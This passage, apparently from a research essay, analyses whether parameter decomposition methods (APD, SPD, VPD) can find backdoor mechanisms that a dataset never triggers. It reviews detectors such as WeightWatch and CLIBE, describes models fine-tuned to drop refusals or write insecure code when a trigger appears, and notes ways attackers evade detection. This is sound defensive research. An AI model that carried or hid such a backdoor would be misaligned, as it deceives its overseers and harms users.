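In a second example, the neuron that detects French text about banks, the weights do read directions that the data activate. The neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), where x₁ is 1 for French text and x₂ is 1 for text about banks. No text in the dataset has both properties, so the neuron stays off no matter how much of either weight an ablation removes, and both weights can have an importance of zero.

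Now add two neurons that the data do use, ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂). The weight matrix has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which is the three-column matrix turned on its side. One way to decompose it is by neuron, with a separate subcomponent for each row. Another is by input:

(1, 0, 1)ᵀ(1, 0) + (0, 1, 1)ᵀ(0, 1)

Here one subcomponent reads "French" and writes to the French neuron and the combined neuron, and the other reads "bank" and writes to the bank neuron and the combined neuron. Writing to the combined neuron has no effect on the dataset, because that neuron is off under every mask. The two decompositions have the same importances and loss, and the decomposition by input leaves no remainder.

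Adding French text about banks does not restore the third subcomponent. On such text, the decomposition by neuron needs three subcomponents and the decomposition by input needs two, so the decomposition by input, which has no separate subcomponent for the combined neuron, now has the lower loss. SPD has also produced a decomposition by input in practice. In a network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, Bushnaq and colleagues found that SPD split the matrix feeding the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one per input feature, each connected to many neurons.

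One could then reasonably treat the combined neuron as a place where two mechanisms meet, not as a mechanism in its own right. On that reading, what the dataset lacks is a combination of mechanisms, and the analyst would still have to predict that combination from its parts. Data containing the combination would help by making the neuron fire, so that someone tracing the network's behaviour on those texts could notice it.

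### Circuits that run on every token

The same kind of ambiguity arises when inputs are always active. Suppose that inputs 1 and 2 are both nonzero at every position in every text. However their two columns are split into two rank-one pieces, both pieces have an importance of 1 everywhere, so the minimality losses do not favor any split. Bushnaq and colleagues saw this in the same 50-neuron network, where SPD split the matrix that reads the neurons into 50 subcomponents, nearly all active together. They explain that such subcomponents "need not align with any particular basis". They saw no problem in that case because they regard the whole matrix as a single mechanism. The result would look the same with two different circuits that both ran all the time.

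The VPD developers predicted on a forum that the method could in theory separate two very frequent circuits. They expected trouble with many circuits in one layer that every position uses, and they did not know whether the method could currently separate even two very frequent ones in practice. The arithmetic supports the prediction. If circuit 1 runs at every position and circuit 2 is absent from a fraction f of positions, the correct split saves an average of f uses per position compared with a split that mixes the two. The saving is one use in every ten positions at f = 0.1 and zero at f = 0.

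In the linear layer, a difference in when two mechanisms are used is not enough to recover both. Suppose that input 3 occurs only alongside input 1, while input 1 also occurs alone. The subcomponents w₁(e₁ + αe₃)ᵀ and (w₃ − αw₁)e₃ᵀ then have the same importances for every value of α, except in special cases where one of them vanishes. The inputs that use mechanism 1 without mechanism 3 fix what the network does with input 1, but fixing mechanism 3 also requires inputs that use it without mechanism 1. An unseen mechanism has no such inputs, because nothing in the dataset uses it.

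### Ablations that wake a circuit

A defender of the methods could reply that an ablation might activate a circuit that the dataset never activates in the intact network. This would change the output and give a training signal about that circuit.

This can happen, as with the neuron that only informal French would activate, where the loss is lower if the French and formality weights stay in one subcomponent. But in that example, nothing else in the matrix reads French or formality. Suppose that two other neurons read them, one each, and that both affect the output. A decomposition by input now has a "French" subcomponent and a "formality" subcomponent, each writing to its own neuron and to the informal-French neuron. On formal French text, both subcomponents have an importance of 1, so their masks stay at 1 and the informal-French neuron receives its usual −0.5. No allowed ablation activates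 it. The decomposition by input therefore has the same loss as one that gives this neuron its own subcomponent, so the loss provides no training signal for choosing between them.

The general obstacle is that ablation tests only the weights it can vary. Weights that share a subcomponent with something the network needs are not ablated when that subcomponent is fully important.

Biases show the same pattern. Braun and colleagues and Bushnaq and colleagues both leave biases whole, as a component that is active on every input, although they note that one could decompose them as an extra column of each weight matrix. If a subcomponent held only the French bank neuron's bias of −1.5, reducing that bias below two thirds of its size would switch the neuron on for any French text whose "French" subcomponent was at full strength. The bias would therefore need an importance of 2/3 on such texts. A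 single subcomponent holding the neuron's two weights and its bias would not need this importance, because scaling all three together never makes the sum positive on the dataset. The loss would then isolate the whole neuron. However, if other neurons in the layer always needed their biases, one permanently active subcomponent could hold every bias in the layer, including this one, and the tie would return.

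An ablation in an earlier layer can also push activations into a direction that is normally empty. Suppose that removing some supposedly unimportant weights changes input 3 of the three-column layer from 0 to a small number ε, on a text where only input 1 is present. Under the three-part split, the output error is m₃ε(1, 1), where m₃ is random between 0 and 1, so the expected squared error is 2ε²/3. Under the two-part split, the subcomponent for input 1 is fully active and passes on all of ε, while the other passes on a random fraction, so the expected squared error is 4ε²/3, twice as large. Random masks would thus give a signal for moving the unseen column out of the used subcomponents. An adversary would remove this difference by leaving every mask at 1, which makes the squared error 2ε² for both splits.

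This signal still does not isolate one unseen mechanism from another. Take two unseen columns, w₃ and w₄, at right angles to each other and of length one, and suppose that ablations sometimes push ε into one of their inputs, never into both. With a separate subcomponent for each column, the expected squared error is ε²/3. With the mixed pair

½(w₃ + w₄)(e₃ + e₄)ᵀ + ½(w₃ − w₄)(e₃ − e₄)ᵀ

it is also ε²/3. Dividing one column equally between two identical subcomponents lowers the error slightly, to about 0.29ε², because two random masks partly average out. So the signal can draw unseen weights into the remainder, but within the remainder it rewards duplication and is indifferent to mixing.

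Training also tends to remove the signal that ablation gives about an unseen circuit. If ablating some weights activates a dormant circuit and changes the output, those weights are by definition causally important on that input. The importance function can learn to mark them as important, so that they are no longer ablated, or the decomposition can combine them with whatever they cancel. Either change leaves the circuit inactive again. The analyst may gain a clue if a subcomponent now counts as important only because it suppresses something else.

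VPD's decomposition of a language model is still far from that point. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave the adversary 20 steps to choose ablations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents, the KL divergence from the original model's output was 0.83. With 160 steps it was 25.3, and with 320 steps it was 40.2. Guessing uniformly among the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would give a divergence of at most about 11, assuming the usual natural logarithms, so the ablated network is confidently wrong after the two longer attacks. Some of this damage could come from activating circuits that ordinary text leaves inactive. It could equally come from wrongly predicted importance values, or from small interference from many inactive circuits that the adversary can add up. The divergence alone is not enough to distinguish these causes or to identify a particular circuit.

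### Gradients that reach unimportant subcomponents

Another reply is that SPD, unlike APD, passes gradients to components that the current input does not need. Christensen and Smith point out that SPD's random masks partly switch on even subcomponents with an importance of zero. If training keeps adjusting these subcomponents, perhaps it can shape them into the correct unseen mechanisms.

In the three-column example, the gradient that reaches w₃e₃ᵀ contains no information about column 3, because x₃ is always zero. It can change only how strongly the subcomponent responds to inputs 1 and 2. This is useful if a dead subcomponent holds some of the weight that the network needs for input 1, because random masking would then change the output, and training would move that weight elsewhere.

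Training clears needed weights out of dead subcomponents, but it has no way to clear unseen weights out of used ones. So in a well-trained decomposition, a large dead subcomponent is good evidence that the network contains weights the dataset does not need, while finding none is not good evidence that the network lacks such weights.

Only the faithfulness gradient affects column 3, and a simplified calculation shows where it would put the weight. Suppose that the column vectors stay fixed at w₁, w₂ and w₃, and that the read directions start with zero as their third entry. Gradient descent on the faithfulness loss then increases each third entry in proportion to the dot product of its column vector with the missing column (1, 1). These dot products are 1, 1 and 2. The process stops when the sum is correct:

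W = w₁(e₁ + ⅓e₃)ᵀ + w₂(e₂ + ⅓e₃)ᵀ + ⅔w₃e₃ᵀ

The third mechanism appears at two thirds of its true strength, and the used subcomponents contain the rest. Even this result requires the favorable assumption that a spare subcomponent already writes in exactly the right direction. In a matrix with hundreds of subcomponents, many of which overlap slightly with the missing column, the same process would divide the column into small parts among them.

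## The case that the weights alone expose unseen mechanisms

A circuit that activates only on a trigger occupies weights even if the trigger never appears in the dataset. In parameter decomposition, the components must sum to the model's parameter vector, so they include those weights regardless of the dataset. Methods that model activations have no comparable constraint. A transcoder, for example, is a wide network that learns to reproduce a layer's outputs from its inputs. If a circuit stays inactive on all the transcoder's training text, the transcoder can fit that text perfectly without representing the circuit, and its accuracy won't reveal that anything is missing.

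Bushnaq and colleagues also argue that a transcoder can fit the data with computations the original layer could not carry out, because it is much wider than that layer and often uses a different nonlinearity. Any combination of parameter components, by contrast, is a valid setting of the original network's weights.

The French bank neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), which is zero on every text in the dataset. A transcoder trained on those texts could fit them by always outputting zero, and it would then also output zero on a new French text about a bank. The network outputs 0.5 on that text, and so does the full sum of its components, however the decomposition divides the two input weights.

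But the full sum is just the original network, and an explanation uses only a few of the components. The causal importance function selects them, and it was trained on the decomposition dataset. If it wrongly gives a component zero importance on a new text, the ablated network's output may differ from the original's. An analyst who compares the two outputs can then conclude that the explanation has left something out. The analyst doesn't need a description of the trigger, but the check works only on text that contains the trigger, and only if the difference is larger than the one ablation already causes on ordinary text.

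### One invented component for every input

Components can sum to the network's weights and still be meaningless. Bushnaq and colleagues show this with a variant of Braun and colleagues' expert networks, inventing one component per input instead of one per task. Each low-rank component reproduces the network's output on its own input, and has an importance of 1 there and 0 on every other input. A leftover component with an importance of 0 on every input makes the sum exact. The invented components are effectively a lookup table of the dataset. Building them requires no knowledge of the network's internals, and they can't be used to predict anything about a new input.

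The problem appears even in a network with a single weight, y = 3a. Suppose the dataset contains the inputs a = 1 and a = 2. The two invented components are then both 3, and the last component is −3. On the input a = 1, the first component alone gives the correct output of 3, so ablating the other two together changes nothing. But ablating only the last component gives an output of 6, and ablating only the second gives 0. Both outputs are wrong, even though both components are marked as unimportant for this input.

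The requirement that unimportant components can be ablated in any combination therefore rules out the lookup table. These three components satisfy it only if all of them are marked as important on both inputs, which makes three uses per input, compared with one for the single component 3.

Bushnaq and colleagues also value the requirement because it lets researchers combine explanations of different inputs. If one set of components explains the output on x₁ and another explains the output on x₂, a network made from both sets should still give approximately the right output on each. Researchers could then build up from explanations of single inputs to explanations of a behaviour such as closing brackets, and eventually of the whole model. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure whether their current decomposition is robust enough for this.

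Unseen mechanisms are hard to test because ablating components, in any combination, rules out invented weights only where the dataset's activations reach them. In the layer with weights (3, 5) whose second input is always zero, the components (3, 40) and (0, −35) sum to the correct weights, and no ablation of the second component changes the output on the dataset. Yet 40 and −35 are as arbitrary as the entries of the lookup table.

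### Weights that read empty directions

An analyst can avoid these arbitrary divisions by not dividing the weights at all. Let Q be the matrix that keeps the part of a vector at right angles to every activation vector in the dataset and removes the rest. For every activation a in the dataset, Qa = 0. The product WQ is then the part of a weight matrix that reads only empty directions. If a decomposition writes W as a sum of subcomponents plus Δ, then

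WQ = Σ_c u_c (Q v_c)ᵀ + ΔQ

The left side depends only on the network and the dataset, so every exact decomposition gives the same result, however it distributes the weights. In the three-column layer, Q keeps the third input and removes the other two, so WQ = w₃e₃ᵀ. This product contains the full unseen column (1, 1), even when the analyst starts from the two-part split, which leaves no remainder.

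The same calculation can find a neuron that never fires. A ReLU neuron that is always off is an empty direction in the matrix that reads the neurons' outputs, so WQ contains everything the neuron would write. The analyst can then look up the neuron's input weights and bias. For the French bank neuron these are 1, 1 and −1.5, and someone who had already identified the two inputs as "French" and "bank" could work out the trigger condition without seeing French text about a bank. This exact test fails with GELU, because the neuron's output is small instead of exactly zero.

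WQ is informative when the dataset leaves some directions empty and few other mechanisms read them. Language models rarely meet both conditions. The two sentences that Christensen and Smith used on GPT-2 small leave more than 740 of the 768 directions empty, so WQ contains almost everything the model has learned. Ordinary amounts of text leave no directions empty, because 768 linearly independent activation vectors span the whole space and two texts of 512 tokens already supply 1,024 vectors. Q is then zero, so WQ is zero whatever the network contains.

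A less strict version would rank directions by how strongly the dataset activates them and examine the weights that read those it activates least. The cut-off is a matter of judgement, and a trigger's read direction may lie mostly outside the weakly activated group. If that group is the weakest tenth of directions and the read direction is random, the group captures on average only a tenth of the read direction's squared length.

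Random weights left over from the start of training are another source of confusion, because they can remain along any direction that the training data also left empty. If a matrix with 768 outputs started with entries of typical size 0.02, each such direction would carry a meaningless column of length about 0.55. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would reduce this problem. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, 100,000 steps would reduce unused weights to about 5 per cent of their starting size. Large weights along an empty direction would then suggest that something in the training data had built them up.

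### The remainder as a warning

If a mechanism's read direction overlaps with ordinary activations, WQ misses it, but the Δ-component and the dead subcomponents may still contain it. Training has checked that the model can do without these parts on the dataset, so a notable amount of weight in them is a warning of a possible unseen mechanism. An analyst can measure that weight without knowing what the trigger is, or whether there is one.

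However, the total size of the remainder is a poor measure of whether it contains an unseen mechanism. In a matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns, a trigger mechanism made of a single rank-one piece, with a column and a row whose lengths multiply to 1, would raise the mean squared entry by only about 0.0000004, because it is spread over 2.4 million entries. That is less than a fifth of the 0.0000024 that VPD left in its Δ-components on average, so the mechanism would be hard to detect from the total.

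The largest singular value is more sensitive because it measures the strongest response to any one direction. If the rest of Δ resembled random noise of that average size, its largest singular value would be about 0.13, and the trigger mechanism's would be almost eight times as large. A real Δ may have its own structure, which would reduce the contrast. The analyst should therefore check the individual singular values of Δ and the size of each dead subcomponent, not just one total.

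Ordinary rare knowledge also produces a remainder. If a model that knows some Icelandic grammar is decomposed on English text, the mechanisms for Icelandic may stay in the remainder along with any backdoor. A small remainder does not rule out a backdoor, as the two-part split showed.

If the remainder contains an isolated rank-one piece, the analyst can try to interpret it without any inputs. Braun and colleagues mention earlier work that projects a model's weights into its vocabulary. In the first layer, the analyst can take the dot product of the piece's read direction with each token's vector and list the highest-scoring tokens. If the trigger is a rare symbol, it should appear near the top. In later layers, activations mix information from many tokens, so the list is harder to interpret.

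### Paying for components in bits

Whether the remainder contains isolated pieces depends on how the decomposition divides it. The faithfulness losses do not care, but a preference for short descriptions might. Braun and colleagues derive APD from the minimum description length principle, according to which the best description of some data is the shortest. Their code describes how the network processes one input by listing the components that it uses. Naming one of C components takes log₂C bits, and stating its attribution takes α bits for every rank. The description length for input x is

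L_MDL(x) = Σ_c s_c(x) · ( α Σ_l rank(P_c,l) + log₂C )

where s_c(x) is 1 if the attribution of component c is not zero and 0 otherwise, and l runs over the weight matrices.

With 1,024 components and α = 8, a name takes 10 bits, so describing one rank-one component takes 18 bits. Stating the attributions of all 1,024 components would take 8,192 bits. If an input uses two rank-one components, describing them takes 36 bits separately but only 26 bits as a single rank-two component, which needs just one name. For inputs that need only one of the two, merging raises the total from 18 bits to 26. The merged version is therefore shorter on average if more than 44 per cent of the inputs that use either component use both. Larger values of α favour separate components, and at α = 0 everything merges into one component, the original network.

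VPD has a similar aim. Bushnaq and colleagues define the description as the subcomponents that matter on an input, together with their indices. They also group subcomponents into larger components by minimising a description length that depends on how often the subcomponents matter at the same position in a text.

Both codes count only the components in use. In APD's formula, a component with s_c(x) = 0 on every input adds no bits, however many unseen mechanisms it contains. VPD's grouping step also has no basis for grouping dead subcomponents, since they are never important at any position and so never important together. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge more generally that the length of this description is only a proxy for the simplicity of the computation, and that they have no principled, general measure of how simple a subcomponent is.

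One could extend the code to also count the length of stating every component once, whether or not it is used. This has a surprising effect on the three-column layer. The table compares the length of stating all the components under four ways of measuring it.

| Price of stating the components | Three-part split | Two-part split |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rank-one pieces | 3 | 2 |
| Nonzero entries in their columns and rows | 7 | 6 |
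| Sum of singular values | 3.41 | 2.83 |
| Sum of squared singular values | 4 | 4 |

None of these penalties favours the three-part split, which lists the unseen mechanism separately, and three of them favour the two-part split, which absorbs it into the other components. The unseen column equals w₁ + w₂, so the shortest description of the matrix reuses the two components already listed. Penalising unused components can therefore encourage the absorption that an analyst wants to prevent.

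APD's simplicity loss could offset this, because its penalty for each use of a component is 0.41 higher in the two-part split (√2 against 1). The two-part split's one-off penalty is 0.59 lower, so if both penalties had equal weight, the three-part split would have the lower total from the second use onwards. SPD and VPD do not penalise size at each use, so adding only a one-off penalty to them would wrongly favour the two-part split.

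### What rank can determine

Suppose that the used subcomponents contain none of the weights of unseen mechanisms and the remainder of a matrix, R, contains all of them. A one-off penalty for each rank-one piece would then favour dividing R into as few pieces as possible, which is its rank r. Any such division has the form R = ABᵀ, where the r columns of A are the directions that the pieces write to and the r columns of B are the directions that they read from.

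Now take any invertible r × r matrix G, and write G⁻ᵀ for the transpose of its inverse. Then

(AG)(BG⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = A G G⁻¹ Bᵀ = ABᵀ = R

The columns of AG and BG⁻ᵀ therefore give another division of R into r rank-one pieces, and a penalty on the number of pieces is the same for both. Every other division into r pieces arises in this way. If R = A′B′ᵀ is such a division, the columns of A′ and the columns of A are both bases of the column space of R, so A′ = AG for some invertible G. Substituting gives AGB′ᵀ = ABᵀ. Since the columns of A are linearly independent, GB′ᵀ = Bᵀ, so B′ = BG⁻ᵀ.

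The rank r determines which spaces the unseen mechanisms read from and write into, but not which input pattern leads to which output. If there are more than r mechanisms, the rank does not determine their number either. For example, the network that stores five features in two dimensions has a matrix of rank two.

The 2 × 2 identity matrix is the simplest example. Suppose that one trigger phrase activates input 1 and makes a model write insecure code, which is output 1, while another phrase activates input 2 and makes the model reveal a password, which is output 2. The true division is

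I = (1, 0)ᵀ(1, 0) + (0, 1)ᵀ(0, 1)

but the identity also equals

½ (1, 1)ᵀ(1, 1) + ½ (1, −1)ᵀ(1, −1)

In the second division, one piece responds to either phrase by writing both behaviours, and the other responds to the difference between the phrases. An analyst who looked at only one piece would describe a trigger mechanism that the network does not have. A penalty on singular values does not distinguish the two divisions, because it is 2 for both.

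The singular value decomposition gives a unique division whenever the singular values differ, but it requires all read directions to be at right angles to each other, and all write directions too. Suppose two equally strong mechanisms have write directions at right angles but read directions 60 degrees apart. The singular values are then about 1.22 and 0.71, so the decomposition is unique, but it recovers neither mechanism because each of its two pieces writes an equal mixture of the two behaviours.

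The exception is a single unseen mechanism of rank one. With r = 1, G is a nonzero number that multiplies the column and divides the row, so the product uvᵀ stays the same. If the remainder contains only this mechanism, the decomposition has recovered it exactly. Only the sign is uncertain, because −u and −v give the same matrix. The analyst knows the line along which the mechanism reads, but not on which side of zero the trigger's activations fall.

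Other measures of simplicity might separate several mechanisms. Counting nonzero entries favors the true division of the identity, which has four in its columns and rows, over the mixed one, which has eight. This count makes sense where the axes are individual neurons, but between layers a network can represent features along any directions, so the count would depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. A penalty could instead depend on how many directions from the used subcomponents are needed to describe a new piece. A mechanism that reads a known "French" direction and writes a known "bank" direction would then get a small penalty, and a mixture of two such mechanisms would get a larger one. None of the three methods includes such a term, and it would not help with a trigger whose representation nothing else in the network uses.

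### Decomposing only the change made by fine-tuning

A dataset may miss a great many of a whole model's mechanisms, so the case where it misses only one seems unlikely. That case is more plausible when someone has planted a backdoor by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. If the analyst also has the original model, subtracting its weights from the fine-tuned model's weights removes everything that fine-tuning left unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest applying VPD to this difference, but they report no experiment that does so.

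Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, tested a simpler method, called WeightWatch, which applies the singular value decomposition to such differences. They explain with a short calculation why the change might have a low rank. Suppose that gradient descent trains a weight matrix M on one fixed input activation v. Every step changes M by a column vector times vᵀ, so after T steps

M_T − M₀ = −η ( Σ_t g_t ) vᵀ

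where η is the learning rate and g_t is the gradient with respect to the matrix's output at step t. The total change has rank one, and it reads exactly v. This is the case in which the division is unique. Real fine-tuning uses many inputs, so the change can have a much higher rank, although inputs that share a trigger may still produce one dominant direction.

Zhong and Raghunathan take the two matrices in each layer that write into the activations between layers, one in attention and one in the MLP. For each matrix they keep the 20 write directions with the largest singular values, which gives 40 per layer. They run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. When a new text produces a similarity outside the recorded range for any direction, the method flags the text and widens the range.

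The method raises few false alarms once it has processed enough text. If n texts come from the same distribution, the newest has at most a 2/n chance of setting a new maximum or minimum along a given direction, so with t directions the false alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 texts, this bound is 4 per cent. The measured rates were below 1 per cent.

The main tests used models that refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. Some were fine-tuned with LoRA, which learns a low-rank change to the weights. Others were trained by fine-tuning all the weights or by reinforcement learning with poisoned data. The table shows how many triggered prompts the method flagged before the model began to reply and by the end of the reply, and how often it flagged ordinary conversations.

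| Fine-tuning | Trigger | Flagged before reply | Flagged by end of reply | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three words, all required | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any one of three words | 27.27% | 66.67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 96.97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| All weights | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
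| All weights | Two words, both required | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| All weights | Either of two words | 93.06% | 93.33% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | One phrase | 99.74% | 99.81% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise these results by saying that the method flagged 93 to 100 per cent of completions, but the third row is well below that range. They attribute the weak result to two of its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in the ordinary conversations used to set the normal range. When they trained a new model with three rarer words, the method flagged 52.53 per cent of prompts before the reply and 69.70 per cent by the end of the reply. The end-of-reply figure barely improved, so common words are probably not the whole explanation.

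In one of the models trained with poisoned reinforcement learning, principal component analysis of the activations, which finds the directions along which they vary most, separated triggered prompts from the rest when it had 313 triggered examples but failed with only ten. A single direction from the weight difference in layer 4 separated the two groups cleanly, whether the requests were harmful or not.

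Removing these directions can also change what a model does. One experiment used a model whose developers had trained it to lose hazardous biological knowledge, which reduced its score on a test of that knowledge from 63.7 to 31.2. Removing the flagged directions from its activations raised the score to 56.2, though at a setting that also flagged 8.54 per cent of ordinary text. The weight difference had therefore pointed to a mechanism that controls the behaviour rather than one that only accompanies it.

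For an analyst who doesn't know the trigger phrase, the most important limitation is that interpreting a direction still requires data. Zhong and Raghunathan interpret a direction by reading the conversations that produced its most extreme similarities. They state that in such an audit they "cannot detect backdoors if no examples with triggers appear during calibration". Because the weights supply the directions without any triggered text, the method can stop a trigger when someone first uses it, but it cannot reveal the phrase in advance. Monitoring works better if the trigger is absent from the earlier conversations, since a trigger among them would widen the normal range.

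Another problem is that many of the directions Zhong and Raghunathan found may combine several functions. For one direction in Llama 3.1 8B, two of the ten sampled conversations concerned Chinese politics, and the others covered unrelated subjects such as programming and translation. We would expect this if the singular value decomposition mixes mechanisms whose directions are not at right angles, though superposition of more mechanisms than dimensions would have a similar effect. Braun and colleagues raise superposition as a general objection to using singular value decomposition on weights, and add that the method treats each layer separately.

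The method also needs the original model. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied it to the weights of fine-tuned models without subtracting the original weights, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others. An attacker who knows the method could evade it by reordering the model's internal dimensions, which makes the subtraction meaningless, but this would leave an unusually large weight difference that a defender could notice.

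### Changing the weights to activate dormant neurons

A detector can also search for a hidden mechanism by altering the weights until the mechanism responds to ordinary text. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for text classifiers with backdoors whose trigger is a style or a sentence structure. Such triggers have no fixed wording, so they are hard to reconstruct by searching over inputs.

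Their method takes a few ordinary texts with one label and searches for a small change to the weights of one attention layer that makes the model assign them a different label. It then checks whether the same change makes the model mislabel other texts with the original label. In a backdoored model, the change tends to activate neurons that already push towards the attacker's chosen label, so it works on many texts in much the same way. In a clean model, the change transfers less well to other texts. The method measures how concentrated the results are and reports a backdoor if they are more concentrated than a standard normal distribution. Zeng and colleagues tested it on 1,544 backdoored and 960 clean models. The average F1 score, which accounts for both missed backdoors and false alarms, was above 0.95.

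Parameter decomposition does not search in this way because its masks only reduce weights, and reducing the French bank neuron's input weights never turns it on. Increasing the "French" weight from 1 to 1.6 would turn it on for any French text, by raising its total input to +0.1. An adversary that could strengthen subcomponents as well as weaken them might therefore detect mechanisms that VPD's adversary cannot reach. But it would also find many changes that matter in any network, because strengthening ordinary components alters the output too.

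Zeng and colleagues avoid that problem by searching for one specific outcome, a wrong label, and testing how well the change transfers. They extend the method to text-generating models by attaching a toxicity detector to the output, but report that backdoors which always produce the same fixed text remain difficult. For the model that inserts security holes, the analyst would have to suspect insecure code and have a detector for it that could guide the search. A positive result would show that the model probably has a backdoor, but not which phrase triggers it.

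## The case that enough training data closes the gap

Gradient descent builds a mechanism because the mechanism lowers the loss on some training input. That input uses the mechanism, so decomposing the network over its whole training data should find the mechanism in use. If the argument holds, a decomposition can miss unseen mechanisms only when it uses less than the full training data. Braun and colleagues designed APD with the full training data in mind, since the method minimises the description length of each data point across the training dataset.

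On this view, the objectives do not constrain the form of a mechanism that no input activates, but with enough data, few such mechanisms remain. The argument depends on whether a decomposition can recover mechanisms that the data activate very rarely, and whether an analyst can obtain data that activate every mechanism.

### Rare mechanisms in the loss

One might expect VPD to discard a mechanism that matters once in a billion tokens, because it hardly affects the average output. An idealised count suggests otherwise. Suppose that a subcomponent has an importance of 1 at n positions in a batch and 0 everywhere else, and let β₃ and β₄ be the weights of the importance and frequency minimality losses. Apart from a constant factor, keeping the subcomponent adds this much to the loss:

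n (β₃ + β₄ log₂(1 + n))

If VPD instead marks the subcomponent as unimportant everywhere, the output is wrong at those n positions. Let e be the average error at each of them, measured as a KL divergence, and let w be the combined weight of the two reconstruction losses. Dropping the subcomponent then costs n·w·e. Dividing both costs by n shows that keeping it pays whenever

w·e > β₃ + β₄ log₂(1 + n)

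The number of uses cancels except inside the logarithm, so the condition is easier to meet for a rare subcomponent than for a common one. Bushnaq and colleagues set β₃ to 0.0002 and β₄ to 0.0001, and w was 1. The table shows the smallest error per use that justifies keeping a subcomponent under these settings.

| Positions in the batch that use the subcomponent | Smallest error that justifies keeping it |
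|---|---|
| 0 | No condition |
| 1 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 | 0.0012 |
| 32,768 (every position) | 0.0017 |

The error from ablating a backdoor easily exceeds these values. If a trigger raises the probability of some token from 0.001 to 0.9, ablating the backdoor causes an error of about 5.9 at that position. Keeping a circuit of ten subcomponents, each needed at ten positions, would add a penalty of only about 0.055. Batches without the trigger add nothing to the error or the penalty, so the comparison is the same whether the trigger appears in every batch or just one. Both are zero only if no batch contains the trigger, and then the objective doesn't determine the mechanism's form.

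However, the loss falls much more when VPD reproduces the triggered output than when it isolates the mechanism behind it. In the three-column layer, an input that uses the third column alone breaks the tie only because the two-part split needs two subcomponents there instead of one. If those two are already in use at 1,000 positions in the batch, one more use of each adds about 0.0013 per subcomponent to the loss, while a separate subcomponent used once adds 0.0003. Isolating the mechanism therefore lowers the loss by about 0.0024, roughly 2,500 times less than the 5.9 reduction from reproducing the output.

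### How often the trigger appears

The expected number of times a trigger appears is its rate in the text multiplied by the number of tokens the decomposition processes. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD for 400,000 steps of 32,768 tokens each, or 13.1 billion tokens. A trigger that occurs at one position in a million would appear about 13,100 times, or once every 30 batches. A trigger that occurs at one position in ten billion would appear 1.3 times on average, with a 27 per cent chance of never appearing.

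For the model that they decomposed, the second case is mostly theoretical. That model was trained on 52.4 billion tokens (100,000 steps of 1,024 texts, each 512 tokens long), so such a trigger would have appeared about five times, probably too few for the model to learn a backdoor. In a training run of ten trillion tokens, the same trigger would appear 1,000 times. A decomposition run as long as VPD's would still include it only 1.3 times on average, and would need about 30 billion tokens for a 95 per cent chance of including it at least once.

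One appearance of the trigger is unlikely to be enough in practice, even though the objective would favour the right answer. The learning rate for the subcomponents starts at 0.00005, and the kind of optimiser Bushnaq and colleagues used typically moves each number by about that much per step. A vector of length one with 768 entries has typical entries of about 0.036, so turning a subcomponent towards a new direction would take several hundred such steps. Momentum lowers that figure somewhat by spreading the effect of each appearance over several steps. Bushnaq and colleagues also limit the size of the gradient at each step, so a rare batch with a very large error cannot move the subcomponents much further. Training has plenty of time for these adjustments if the trigger appears once per million positions, but not if it appears only once or twice in the whole run.

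The analyst could also miss the result, because the rarer trigger's rate is 10,000 times below the mean importance that a subcomponent needs to count as alive. The analyst could look at each subcomponent's largest importance value instead, but Bushnaq and colleagues report that subcomponents often have very small, meaningless importance values, which makes it hard to choose a cut-off.

Bushnaq and colleagues' automatic labelling has a similar limit. It gives a language model up to 30 passages of 41 tokens on which a subcomponent matters and asks for a short label. Finding 30 passages for a trigger that occurs once in ten billion positions would take about 300 billion tokens, roughly 23 times as many as the decomposition used. They labelled only the 10,000 most frequently used subcomponents, because the rest matter too rarely to label reliably. An analyst looking for a backdoor may need fewer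 passages, since even one would contain the trigger phrase.

### When the analyst lacks the data

Developers who release only a model's weights may never describe the data they fine-tuned it on, so an analyst can lack any example of a backdoor's trigger. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, planted backdoors in two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, by fine-tuning each on sets of 1,000 examples, one in ten of which contained a trigger. An analyst with one of these sets would have about 100 examples of the trigger, but even all of the pre-training text might contain none.

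Reinforcement learning raises a different difficulty because the model produces much of its own training text by acting in an environment and receiving rewards. The finished model would behave differently in the same environment, so nobody can recover the original inputs unless the developers saved the transcripts.

An attacker who poisons a training dataset has good reason to leave the poisoned examples out of any copy that others will see. Yu and colleagues also describe an earlier attack, BadEdit, which inserts a backdoor by editing the weights of a model's MLP layers. In that case, the model's original training data need not contain any examples of the trigger.

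Analysts who have all the data may still decompose on only part of it to save computing time. Using a random tenth of the data cuts the expected number of examples that activate each mechanism to a tenth, which matters little for common mechanisms but a great deal for those with only a few examples. Using a narrow subset, such as legal documents, leaves out some mechanisms altogether. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest using a narrow subset for targeted studies or edits, which is reasonable for someone who already knows which behaviour to study but a poor choice for someone looking for a behaviour that nobody has reported.

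### Weights that the full training data no longer use

Even the complete training data may leave some mechanisms inactive, because the network changed as it trained on that data. Each training step changes a weight matrix along the activation vectors the network produces at that step. Later steps also change the layers before that matrix, so the same text produces different activations. Suppose a layer learns early in training to respond to the phrase "Dear Sir" along one direction, and the preceding layers later come to represent the phrase along another. The weights that respond to the old direction remain until weight decay or further training removes them, even though no training text activates them any more. They would matter only if some new input could still produce activations along the old direction.

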